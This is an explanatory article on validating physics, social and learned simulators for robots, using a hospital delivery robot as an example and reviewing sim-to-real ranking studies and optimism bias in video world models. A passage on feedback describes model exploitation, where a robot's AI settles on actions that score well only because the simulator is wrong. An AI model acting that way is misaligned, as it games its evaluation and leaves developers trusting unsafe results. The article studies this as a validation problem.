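# Validating simulators that guide robots in physical and social settings

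## What does it mean to validate a simulator that a robot depends on?

Engineers increasingly train and test robots in simulators before letting them work among people. A simulator is a program that computes how a situation would unfold. It may use the equations of physics, hand-written rules, recorded data, or a model trained on large amounts of video. Validating a simulator means finding out whether it matches reality well enough for a stated purpose. When a robot shares its space with people, the simulator has to model both the robot and the people accurately enough for that purpose.

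The example used here is a delivery robot that carries blood samples along a hospital corridor. The robot and its figures are invented, but similar robots already work in hospitals. In PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026), a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre recalls making 10 to 15 trips a day with specimens, a job that some hospitals now give to machines. Diligent Robotics (2026), whose robot Moxi makes deliveries for care teams, reports five years of operations and more than 25 hospitals. The example robot's developer has two simulators. One computes the behaviour of the wheels, floor and sensors, such as how far the robot rolls after braking or what its laser scanner returns from a glass door. The other computes the behaviour of people, such as a nurse hurrying to a bed or a visitor who stops suddenly to read a sign. The two have to run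 together because the nurse's path depends on where the robot is, and the scanner's readings depend on where the nurse is.

The robot's policy is the program that turns those readings into motion commands. When the policy runs inside the simulators, each command moves the simulated robot, which changes the next reading and therefore the next command. Engineers call this a closed-loop run. A recording cannot provide one because the people in it walk the same way whatever the robot does. *GROVE* (Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of simulators that replay recorded pedestrians.

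A world model is a learned simulator. Given the present state x and a candidate action a, it returns probabilities for the next state, p(x′ | x, a), often as generated video. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the role of the action. A model that produces convincing footage of a corridor is of little use for control if the footage is the same whether or not the robot brakes. A digital twin is a simulator of one particular real object or site, kept up to date by its operators with data from that object or site. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a report from the US National Academies, adds that information must flow both ways. Data from the corridor updates the model, and the model informs decisions that change the corridor.

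### Three separate checks

People often confuse verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The corridor robot's stopping distance can illustrate the differences. If only friction limits braking, a robot moving at speed v stops in a distance v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction between wheel and floor and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, with μ at 0.5, the stopping distance is about 10 centimetres.

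Verifying the simulator means checking that the program solves the equation correctly, so that it returns 10 centimetres for μ = 0.5. This can be done without visiting the hospital. Validating it means driving the real robot down the real corridor, braking and measuring the stopping distance. If the robot takes 18 centimetres to stop because its brakes engage late, the simulator is wrong about this robot even though the code has no errors. Uncertainty quantification means working out how much the answer could vary, given what nobody knows exactly. If cleaners mop the floor during the shift, and μ could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5, the simulator should return a range from 10 to about 25 centimetres rather than a single figure.

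The simulated people need the same checks, but validating them is much harder than verifying them. Many simulated walkers follow the social force model, in which a goal pulls each person forward while walls and other people push them away. A programmer can verify fairly quickly that the code computes those forces as written. But inspecting the code can't show whether nurses on a night shift move like that, which requires evidence about the nurses themselves.

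### Valid for which use?

Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, defines a model's validity relative to its purpose. If a model must answer several questions, its developers must establish its validity for each one. He also wants them to set the acceptable range of error before they start building the model, or very soon after. For the corridor robot, that range might well be asymmetric. Let D be the simulated stopping distance minus the real one. If D is positive, the real robot stops shorter than predicted and loses a little time, but if D is negative, it travels farther than predicted and could hit someone. A developer might therefore accept any D between −1 and +5 centimetres.

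The range has to hold across the conditions in which the robot will work. By Sargent's rule, a model that fails under any one set of conditions in its intended domain is invalid, and even success under many sets does not guarantee success throughout that domain. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) provides the kind of data a developer could use to check simulated walkers. Its 320 trials with a real wheeled robot and real people tested eight controllers five times each in eight kinds of encounter, and tracked everyone's position to within millimetres. But the 30 participants were volunteers aged 20 to 40, and they walked in a space of 4 by 5 metres. Even a simulator that reproduced their movements perfectly would be untested for people who move differently, such as an 80-year-old walking with a drip stand.

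Conditions can differ even within one building. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) used ethnographic data from a hospital to study how the organisation of work affected the way people dealt with an autonomous delivery robot. According to Boinot's summary of the study in *A robot as a co-worker?*, relations with the robot were better in the post-natal unit, where emergencies were rarer and staff had less to do at once. A developer who had fitted simulated staff to data from that unit would have no good reason to trust the simulation in a busier one.

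A simulator's purpose matters most when a developer moves from comparing policies to estimating risk. Suppose policy A hits someone in 1 of every 100 real deliveries and policy B in 2 of every 100. The simulated walkers dodge the robot too easily, so the simulator estimates 1 in 1,000 for A and 2 in 1,000 for B. It ranks the policies correctly, but a developer who uses it to decide whether A may run at all will be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten. At 40 deliveries a day, the hospital would expect a collision every 25 days and have one every two and a half days. A simulator can also estimate risk fairly accurately and still rank the policies wrongly. If the true rates are 1.0 and 1.2 per cent and the simulator gives 1.2 and 1.0, both estimates are within about a fifth of the truth, but the ranking is backwards. The developer can tell which kind of error the simulator makes only by running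 the same policies in the simulator and in the real corridor.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an error "decision critical" if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans count as feasible, which plan ranks as safest, or which action the robot takes. Their test compares the decisions that follow from a reference model with those from an altered one, and scores 1 if any differ and 0 otherwise. A blurred poster on the corridor wall would score 0, and a missing wheelchair might well score 1. This score is more useful than the average pixel error in a predicted video. But the test needs a trustworthy reference model, and it is hard to get one for people in corridors.

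How accurate a simulator must be is still partly a matter of judgement. Sargent concedes that the minimum accuracy a model needs has received little attention, and notes that the cost of validation rises faster and faster as the required confidence increases. He also prefers that the model's users or an independent team, rather than its developers, decide whether it is valid.

Two simulators that each pass their own tests can still produce errors when joined, so the developer has to validate the joined system as well as its parts. For example, suppose the simulated robot brakes slightly late. A simulated nurse sidesteps to avoid it, the robot's policy steers the same way, and an error too small to matter in either program grows as it passes between them. The National Academies warn that coupling the parts of a digital twin can produce similar instabilities.

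### What an error costs

Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model: training a policy, testing it, and choosing actions while the robot runs. The same division works for any simulator.

In training, the developer runs the policy through many simulated deliveries and adjusts it according to the results. The finished policy may never consult the simulator again, but it can keep behaviour it learned from the simulator's errors. In *A Hybrid Approach to Indoor Social Navigation* (2025), for example, the simulated pedestrians by default treat the robot as another pedestrian and do their share to avoid collisions. Unless the researchers switch this off, a policy trained among such pedestrians could come to depend on people making room, which a surgeon reading a phone will not do. Evidence on how well policies transfer to the real world is mixed. Trepella and colleagues meant to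 include controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score), but found that most of those trained with social costs coped poorly with the real world. In *NavIsaacLab* (2026), by contrast, a policy trained entirely in simulation steered a real robot through a busy school corridor with no further tuning. That trial and a second one in a lobby show that transfer can work, but not how often. Developers can still catch training errors before release by testing the policy in a real corridor.

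A simulator error in testing is harder to catch, because the test often determines whether the robot is deployed at all. The simulator produces a number and a person acts on it, perhaps by releasing an unsafe policy to every hospital the fleet serves or by shelving a good one. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such evidence depends on how independent the simulator is of the policy under test and on whether the simulated conditions cover those of real use. If the same unrealistically nimble walkers appear in both training and testing, the policy may pass because of the error that should have made it fail.

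When a robot consults a simulator as it moves, an error can cause a collision within seconds. The planner compares a few candidate actions (slow down, pass on the left, wait) and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. Its model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. Frequent correction helps. The controllers in the RESONATE trials updated 20 times a second, so at its top speed of 0.6 metres per second the robot travelled 3 centimetres between updates. A popular learned controller updated only once every two seconds on the same onboard computer, which would have meant 1.2 metres of travel, and the researchers left it out as unsafe. A simulator used for planning therefore has to be fast as well as accurate.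 It may need to predict only a few seconds ahead, whereas one used to estimate a collision rate has to predict rare events accurately over thousands of deliveries.

Two kinds of feedback can make an initially sound validation unreliable. First, the robot's AI adapts to the simulator. Training and planning both search for actions that score well, and they may settle on some that do so only because the simulator is wrong, which researchers call model exploitation. Second, people adapt to the robot. Staff who notice that it always yields may start cutting in front of it. The robot has then changed their behaviour by acting on a prediction about it, which is called a performative effect. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) lists continual validation, repeated as the system and its surroundings change, among the areas that still need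 research.

### What exists and what is proposed

No well-known public account describes a developer combining detailed simulators of physics and people for a hospital robot and checking both against the building where the robot works. Someone may have done this without publishing it.

The closest case in service is a simulator for driverless taxis. Waymo (2026), which runs the taxis, describes a world model that generates matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) for scenes its cars may never have met. Its engineers can change the car's own actions, the road layout, the signals and the behaviour of other road users. The system serves cars that have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. However, the account is the company's own and consists of demonstrations, with no figures for how closely simulated road users behave like real ones. An engineer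 who scripts a reckless driver learns how the car copes with him, but not how often such drivers turn up or how they would respond to the car.

In hospitals, physical simulation is further along than social simulation. Diligent Robotics developed its latest Moxi robot with Isaac Sim, a robot simulator from the chip maker NVIDIA, and has added its own world model, which learns from the fleet's experience. The company's headline figures cover perception speed and hours of running time, but not how closely simulated corridors match real ones. NVIDIA also reports that Foxconn trained a nursing robot, Nurabot, in simulated hospitals.

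NVIDIA's *Using Simulation to Build Robotic Systems for Hospital Automation* sets out a recipe that ends with a step named "Validate before deployment". In that step, the developer tests the policy inside the simulator, which is useful but assumes that the simulator itself is valid. In picking up and placing a surgical tray, one policy succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts in the first simulated scene, 31 per cent in the second, and none in the third and fourth. Training on more varied synthetic images raised the last two figures to 37 and 30 per cent. Since success can vary this much between simulated rooms, developers need to measure separately how it changes between a simulated room and a real one. The National Academies judged that publicity about digital twins in general "outweighs the evidence base of success", and these hospital examples give little reason to revise that judgment.

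Research platforms come closer to the full combination. GROVE turns a written description, such as seven people queuing at a hospital reception, into simulated pedestrians who move and react inside Isaac Sim or Gazebo, another robot simulator. Its developers had a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, score the realism of the results. Such a score can detect a queue that looks wrong, but it is weak evidence about how people in a particular hospital walk. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) claims more than its evidence supports. Its simulated pedestrians follow the social force model towards random destinations, with natural-looking animation, and the paper claims that these settings "guarantee" a close match with real crowds. Hospital staff do not walk to random destinations, and natural-looking animation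 does not make the simulated routes more realistic.

Other researchers have started from the social side. *IndoorWorld* (2025) observes that simulated societies whose characters run on language models often have an oversimplified physical world, and it ties its own characters' actions to objects in an indoor space. *Virtual Community* (2025) puts robots and humanoid characters into a single physics engine. Both are research platforms, and robots doing real tasks such as deliveries do not yet depend on them. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, describes simulators that combine efficient training with greater social realism as future work.

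## How well do simulated tests predict what a robot does in the real world?

Most of what researchers know about how well simulated tests predict real behavior comes from robot arms. An arm bolted to a table can repeat a task hundreds of times, a researcher can return the objects to their starting positions, and nobody walks through the scene. The corridor robot has none of these advantages, so for that robot the results from arms are closer to a best case than a typical one.

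The robot arms in recent studies run generalist policies, also known as vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction ("put the banana in the bowl") and return motor commands. Developers produce new versions faster than they can test them on hardware, and they mostly want a simulator to show which version is better.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, an early simulator for predicting how robots perform in the real world, and compared it with real arms in over 1,500 paired runs. They built the scenes by hand and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. This method requires a fixed camera, but most generalist policies also rely on a camera mounted on the robot's moving wrist, as Jain, Zhang and colleagues note in *POLARIS*. SIMPLER's scenes are now dated, but later researchers still use its procedure and its measure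 of ranking errors.

### Running the same test twice

In a paired evaluation, researchers run the same policies from matching starting states in the simulator and in reality. They first choose the policies, often including several checkpoints (versions of one policy saved at different stages of training), and then fix a list of starting states. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, laid a grid over the table and varied each object's position and angle, which gave them between 16 and 27 starting states per task. They overlaid the simulated image of each state on the live camera image, and an operator moved the real object until the two matched. With a video model, researchers instead arrange the real scene first, photograph it and give the model the photograph as its first frame.

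Each policy then runs from each starting state in both the real world and the simulator. Because the runs are closed-loop, small differences can grow, so one run may succeed and another fail even if they began identically. Researchers therefore compare averages rather than single runs. They score each run as a success or failure, or by how many steps of the task the robot completed. They then average each policy's scores separately for the real world and the simulator, which gives a real score R and a simulated score S.

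Scoring can also introduce errors. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people judged the real runs, while a program judged the simulated ones from the objects' exact positions. A generated video doesn't include exact positions, so a person or another AI system has to watch it and judge the run.

### Three measures of agreement

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, shows how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

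r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, about 0 if they show no linear trend, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is the same calculation applied to the policies' ranks instead of their scores, so it depends only on their order.

Neither coefficient shows how much a wrong ranking would cost. Swapping two policies that perform almost equally well does little harm, whereas swapping a good one with a bad one could ruin a product. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) with SIMPLER. For n policies:

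V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if (Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ), and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

To compute it, take each policy in turn and find the policies that the simulator places on the wrong side of it. Note the largest real gap among those mistakes, then average these worst gaps over all the policies. Zero means no ranking errors. Here are three invented policies and two invented simulators:

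| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 80% | 50% | 45% |
| Simulator X | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Simulator Y | 40% | 60% | 30% |

Simulator X swaps B and C, which differ by 5 points in reality. The worst gap is 0 for A and 0.05 for each of the others, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. Simulator Y swaps A and B, which differ by 30 points, so its MMRV is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0)/3 = 0.20. Spearman's ρ is 0.5 for both, because each simulator swaps one pair of neighbours. Pearson's r is 0.89 for X and −0.06 for Y. A developer who picked the top policy in simulator X would get A, but one who used simulator Y would get B, whose real success rate is 30 points lower.

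MMRV can also be misleading when scores are tied. Suppose a simulated task is so hard that every policy fails every time. Because the formula uses strict inequalities, each tie counts against only the weaker policy of the pair. The worst gaps are then 0 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.35 for C, which gives an MMRV of 0.22. This simulator provides no information, yet its score is only slightly worse than simulator Y's and better than the 0.33 of a simulator that reverses the order completely. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they modelled a rope-threading task in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator. The correlation r was only 0.24, but the MMRV of 0.27 looked less bad. They attributed this to low success rates throughout.

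All three measures also fail to detect a consistent error. A simulator that predicted exactly half the real success rate for each of A, B and C would get a perfect result on every measure.

### Building the scene by hand, or filming it

In a hand-built simulator, someone models each object and room, and a physics engine computes how things move. Jain and colleagues tested five generalist policies on LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of this kind, with 4,500 simulated runs per policy. Nearly all scored between 90 and 95 per cent. On real robots, the same policies ranged from poor to good, a difference the benchmark scores barely reflected.

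Hand-built simulators predict real results better when their developers fit them to a particular robot. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated arm followed a different path from a real one given the same commands. They adjusted 14 numbers describing friction and inertia in its joints until the simulated arm reproduced three recorded movements. They then compared nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real runs, covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change to the scene or the objects. The simulated scores were in the right order and also close in value to the real ones.

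However, REALM offers 15 kinds of change, and this check covered only visual and behavioural ones, such as different lighting or a different object position. It did not cover changes that only reword the instruction, so it does not test Sedlacek and colleagues' finding that rewording is surprisingly hard for the policies. That finding comes from about 4,000 simulated runs per policy across all the changes. Smaller real-world tests by other researchers support many of their findings.

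Researchers can build a simulated room from video instead of modelling it by hand. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many small coloured blobs, and software adjusts the blobs until pictures of them match the video from every angle. The blobs supply only the scene's appearance, so for POLARIS, Jain and colleagues also extract a solid surface from the reconstruction and load it into a physics engine, which lets objects collide with surfaces such as tables. A generative model produces the movable objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually under an hour in total.

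The test of POLARIS used five policies in six scenes, with 20 runs per policy in each scene on a real robot, or 600 altogether. The paper also reports over 93,000 simulated runs, but the main comparison used 1,500 of them (50 per policy in each scene), so most of the others must have been for variations and rival methods. The average r was 0.83, and the plain calculation gave at least 0.81 in every scene. POLARIS scores also correlated at 0.98 with RoboArena, a ranking that several laboratories compile from tests on real robots. But RoboArena had no results for one of the five policies, so that correlation is based on only four.

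Jain and colleagues could not rank the policies reliably using reconstructed scenes alone. They first had to train each policy briefly on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes. The simulator therefore tests a slightly altered version of the policy that the real robot runs. They argue that the extra training only adapts the policy to how the simulation looks, and their evidence is good, since demonstrations from unrelated rooms worked about as well as demonstrations from the test rooms. But too much of this training weakened the correlation between simulated and real results, so a developer has to validate the simulator and the extra training together.

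Zhang and colleagues used no such training, and they worked with soft objects, which physics engines handle badly. Their robot packed a plush sloth into a box, threaded a rope through a clip and pushed a T-shaped block into position. To model each object, they filmed a person handling it, represented it as a web of small masses joined by springs, and adjusted the springs until the model moved like the object in the video. They also corrected the colours, because the phone that scanned the scene and the robot's cameras record colour differently. Pearson's r was 0.94 for the toy, 0.90 for the rope and 0.92 for the block.

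When the researchers removed one correction at a time, how far r fell depended on the task. Without the colour correction, r for the block fell from 0.92 to 0.53, whereas using the wrong friction barely changed it. For the toy, giving every spring the same stiffness lowered r from 0.94 to 0.69. A developer can't tell by looking at a simulator which of its flaws will matter. Testing many checkpoints, some of which failed most of the time, also helped raise r, because policies that vary widely in ability are easier to rank than a handful of finished policies that are all fairly good.

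### Generating the test as video

An action-conditioned video model, a world model that produces its predictions as video, needs no physics engine, so nobody has to model shapes, weights or friction. But it gives testers less control, as Sedlacek and colleagues note. A tester cannot set an object's mass, and nothing guarantees that the generated motion obeys physics.

These models fail most often when the robot touches an object. Jain and colleagues ran their five policies in Ctrl-World, an open video model. Objects behaved so strangely on contact that people found the runs hard to score, and the MMRV was 0.23.

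In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ranked policies much more accurately. They trained a video model on DROID, a large public collection of robot-arm recordings, and started each simulated run from the first images of a real RoboArena test. They ran eight policies, producing 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, scored each run from 0 to 5 using one frame per second. The policies' average scores correlated with the RoboArena ranking at r = 0.989 and ρ = 0.970. The whole process took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

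But the 0.989 correlation uses graded scores rather than success rates alone. A run scores 5 if the robot completes the task, but it can score 3 or 4 if the video breaks down after the robot has touched the object. This sensibly avoids blaming a policy for the simulator's faults, and it improved the ranking. When Jeon and colleagues counted only successes, r was 0.901. The judge, GPT-4o, also scored roughly one point higher on average than people did in about 100 videos that they checked, and it sometimes marked a run as successful when nothing in the scene had moved. Adding a point to every policy's average does not change r, so the correlation can be nearly perfect even when the scores are a fifth of the scale too high.

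Video models are also getting faster and more stable. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on a consumer graphics card. The paper reports a strong correlation between performance in the simulator and real performance.

### The Veo study

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) checked a video model against more than 1,600 real trials. They work at Google DeepMind, which also develops the policies they tested. They trained Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on robot recordings until it could generate what four cameras would see as a two-armed robot moved through a given series of poses.

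The basic test used eight checkpoints of one policy, five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated run lasted 8 seconds, and people marked each video as a success or a failure. The simulated tests ranked the eight checkpoints accurately, and the predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low. The researchers report that the model still has difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects, and they show one video in which an object appears from nowhere beside the gripper. Other learned simulators make the opposite error and show successes where the real robot would fail.

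Next, the researchers used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. They then built each edited scene on a real table and ran five checkpoints in it. For the best checkpoint, the video model predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. These predictions matched the real trials well, with an MMRV of 0.06 and an r of 0.86 across the conditions. The videos also suggested that many failures happened because the robot went for familiar objects. For example, a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl went for a banana, which it knew from training. The checkpoints were harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because they all did badly.

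In the safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues looked for scenes in which a sensible-sounding instruction could lead to harm. They generated pairs of images and instructions and filtered them with an AI model. The model kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard, the danger could not be worked out from the image or the instruction alone, and either the instruction was ambiguous or a person was within reach. In one simulated run, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a human hand on the way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was still lying on it. When the researchers set up both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

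This is useful evidence because it shows that a video model can reveal a real danger before anyone puts a hand near the robot. But the researchers give only examples, not rates of false alarms or missed hazards. To measure false alarms, they would have to recreate every scene the simulator flagged and count how many were harmless. Measuring missed hazards takes more work, since it means running the real robot in scenes that looked safe in simulation. If a simulator flagged 10 scenes out of 200 and all 10 proved dangerous, it would have raised no false alarms, but without testing the other 190 scenes, nobody would know whether they contained no hazards or 30.

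A simulator that underestimates how often a robot succeeds may also underestimate how often it harms people. If the simulated gripper tends to miss a block, it may also miss a person's hand beside the block, even when the real gripper could hit it.

### Where the measures mislead

It is tempting to line up the correlations from these studies and pick the best simulator, but each group chose its own policies and tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) offers a fairer comparison of three hand-built simulators. Its researchers took five recent policies and nine tabletop tasks, which they set up in the simulators and on a real arm. They varied the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the object itself. In total they made 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The averages over these kinds of change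 were:

| Simulator | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's last place suggests that a validation can expire. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation in 2024 with the policies of the time. Two years later, with newer policies and different tasks, most of it had gone. (SIMPLER had no test for unfamiliar objects and skipped two of the tasks, so its averages cover less.)

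Averages also hide large differences between test conditions. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but had no correlation with it when they changed the lighting or blurred the image.

Which simulator is better can depend on the measure. For changes in appearance, SIMPLER had higher correlations than REALM, with a ρ of 0.7 against 0.6 and an r of 0.70 against 0.67. But its MMRV was worse, at 0.102 against REALM's 0.046. SIMPLER ranked the fourth-best policy second, above two policies that did better in reality, at least one of them by a wide margin. REALM made more ranking errors, but they were between policies whose real performance was closer. SIMPLER ranked the best policy first and REALM ranked it second, so SIMPLER would have been more useful to a developer who only wanted to find the best policy.

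With so few policies, a simulator can also score well by chance. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those give a ρ of 0.7 or more against any fixed order, so a simulator that ranked policies at random would do that well about one time in nine. *A Practical Recipe* warns that Pearson's r becomes unstable when the policies have similar success rates. In that case MMRV can look good even for a useless simulator, because it can never exceed the largest real gap between two policies. If all of them succeed between 70 and 75 per cent of the time, MMRV cannot be higher than 0.05.

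A simulator can also rank policies tolerably well and still mislead a developer about why they fail. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout and then changes in appearance. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance by far the most and unfamiliar objects had only a minor effect, so a team relying on it would have worked on the wrong problem. Only REALM ranked the three factors in the same order as the real tests.

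The researchers then improved REALM's agreement with real results by training the policies on a few simulated demonstrations, much as Jain and colleagues had done. The average ρ rose from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated results were less accurate about which changes did the most damage than they were with none. The researchers found the best number by comparing each version with real results, so a developer without real results would not know how many to use.

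### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation over a few policies shows that the simulator can probably rank similar policies roughly correctly on similar tasks, but it does not establish how often any of them will succeed. When Jain and colleagues varied the friction and weight of the simulated objects by up to 20 per cent and the arm's controller settings by up to 10 per cent, every policy's score dropped, but r stayed at 0.76 or above. In *A Practical Recipe*, replacing a banana with a carrot or a cucumber changed the success rates but not the order of the policies. Rankings hold up under errors like these because the errors affect all the policies in much the same way. The errors still make the success rates less accurate, and Jain and colleagues say theirs need a lot more work.

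A developer can correct for a consistent error by fitting a line, real = a + b × simulated, to policies with known real scores. This requires real trials, and the line may not fit a policy of a different type. One of the five policies in POLARIS did much worse in simulation than its real performance would suggest, perhaps because it was not trained on robot data until its final training stage.

Rare harms are even harder to detect in real trials. If a policy injures someone once in 1,000 runs, 1,600 real trials would have about a one in five chance of including no injury. With 20 trials per policy and scene, as in POLARIS, even a harm that occurs once in 100 runs would not appear about four times out of five. The scores also don't record harm, so a robot that squeezes someone's fingers and then picks up the right block is still scored as having completed its task.

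Claims about new settings need particular care. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to look like mine tunnels, operating rooms, nuclear facilities and other places where testing is difficult. The resulting scores correlated with the RoboArena ranking at 0.970, and they conclude that the method could evaluate policies safely before deployment in such places. But RoboArena's robots had not worked in those places, so the experiment shows only that the simulated ranking barely changes when the background does. Finding out whether the real ranking would change in a mine would require testing robots in one. Choromanski and colleagues built real versions of their edited scenes, which makes their evidence stronger, but the changes were limited to cloths, toys and unfamiliar objects on the same kind of table.

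Researchers have made similar comparisons for robots that drive through rooms, including a 2020 study with the simulator Habitat. For the hospital corridor, the larger gap is that none of the arm studies required a simulated person to respond to the robot as a real one would. The nearest case is the hand beside the red block, where the test was whether the robot would touch the hand, not whether the person would pull it away.

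## Do learned simulators show a robot failing when it would fail?

Many learned simulators, unlike the Veo model, too often show a robot succeeding when it would fail. For example, a gripper closes on the air beside a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows the fruit rising with the gripper. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimism bias and measures it as the share of failing actions for which a model shows success.

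In a safety test, showing a failure as a success is more dangerous than showing a success as a failure. Suppose a robot arm would drop 10 of every 100 sample racks it lifts. If the simulator shows 8 of those drops as successful lifts and makes no other errors, the developer sees a success rate of 98 per cent instead of 90 and has no reason to check those 8 lifts. If it instead shows 8 good lifts as drops, the developer will probably repeat them on the real arm, losing some time but finding nothing wrong. A planner can make false successes more harmful by selecting actions that succeed only in the simulator.

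### How a missed grasp comes to look like a good one

Most robot recordings show a task going well, because people demonstrate tasks properly and often discard failed attempts. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such recordings combines two factors:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

The first factor describes what usually follows from a scene, and the second describes how the action changes that outcome. If almost every recording that begins with a gripper above a banana ends with the banana in a bowl, the scene alone is enough to predict the ending, so training may not teach the model the second factor well. When a test supplies an action that puts the gripper 3 centimetres too far to the left, the model may still show the banana ending up in the bowl.

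Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simplified version of this. If the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation x, then any predictor f(x, a) that uses both the situation and the action has a counterpart, h(x) = f(x, π(x)), that ignores the action. The two make the same prediction on every training example, so the data give no reason to prefer f. They can differ only for actions other than π(x), and a safety test needs to include such actions.

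The data are more informative if they include two actions from the same situation, one that succeeds and one that fails. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50 per cent, which gives a total loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, for the pair under the usual logarithmic loss. A predictor that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero. The proof shows only that a model could fit its data while ignoring actions. A real network may also learn from similar situations, so experiments are needed to determine whether it ignores actions.

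### Disturbing a good action

MiraBench starts from successful manipulation and disturbs the actions in six ways. The robot grips too weakly, lets go too early, loses its hold while carrying the object, shakes on contact, tilts its wrist or overshoots as it approaches. The first image stays the same. For models that accept only text, Yang and colleagues describe the disturbance in words. A vision-language model then judges whether the generated video shows the expected failure. These are some of the results for 12 model configurations:

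| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures shown as failures |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same, after further training | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same, after further training | 92% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 35.9% |
| WAN 2.1 | 58% | 87.2% |

The further training used mostly successful recordings of a humanoid robot. It greatly improved DreamDojo, a robot world model, on ordinary tasks, but the smaller version then showed fewer than half as many failures as before. Kling, a commercial video generator, completed every ordinary task but turned most failures into successes. WAN 2.1, another general video generator, scored best on failures. But it also failed to show success in 42 per cent of ordinary tasks, so some of its correct failures may come from general difficulty completing tasks.

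MiraBench also relies on basic physics to establish that a disturbed action should fail, which is less certain than running the action. When Xu and colleagues ran the same six kinds of disturbance at five strengths in LIBERO, the physics-based benchmark, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered runs still succeeded. MiraBench's disturbances may be stronger, but some of the videos it counts as optimistic could still be correct.

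### The arm is in the right place, but the fruit isn't

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares generated videos with recordings of 335 real episodes of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In 60 of these, a policy controlled the robot. In the other 275, people operated a robot or used their own hands; these episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts each, about 40 per cent of which failed. The researchers gave seven models an episode's first image and recorded actions, and scored the resulting videos from 0 to 100. They did not test every model on every type of robot or hand.

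One score measures how closely the simulated arm and the object it handles match their real positions. Over the first 30 seconds with AgiBot's G2 robot, the model IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Every model scored higher for the arm than for the object in every setting. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, whereas the object's path depends on whether the fingers touch it and whether it slips. A viewer who watches the arm can therefore easily miss errors in the object's position.

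Another score measures whether each attempt ended in the right state, for example with a cup in the gripper. In one generated video, the arm stayed close to its real path, but a drawer that the real robot had closed remained open. GE-Sim 2.0, the best model overall on the AgiBot robot, scored 60.3 for end states over complete episodes. About 60 per cent of attempts succeeded, so a model that always showed success would score about 60 if each attempt had a single yes-or-no outcome. This comparison is rough because the actual score averages several criteria. The averages combine successful and failed attempts, so they don't give an optimism rate.

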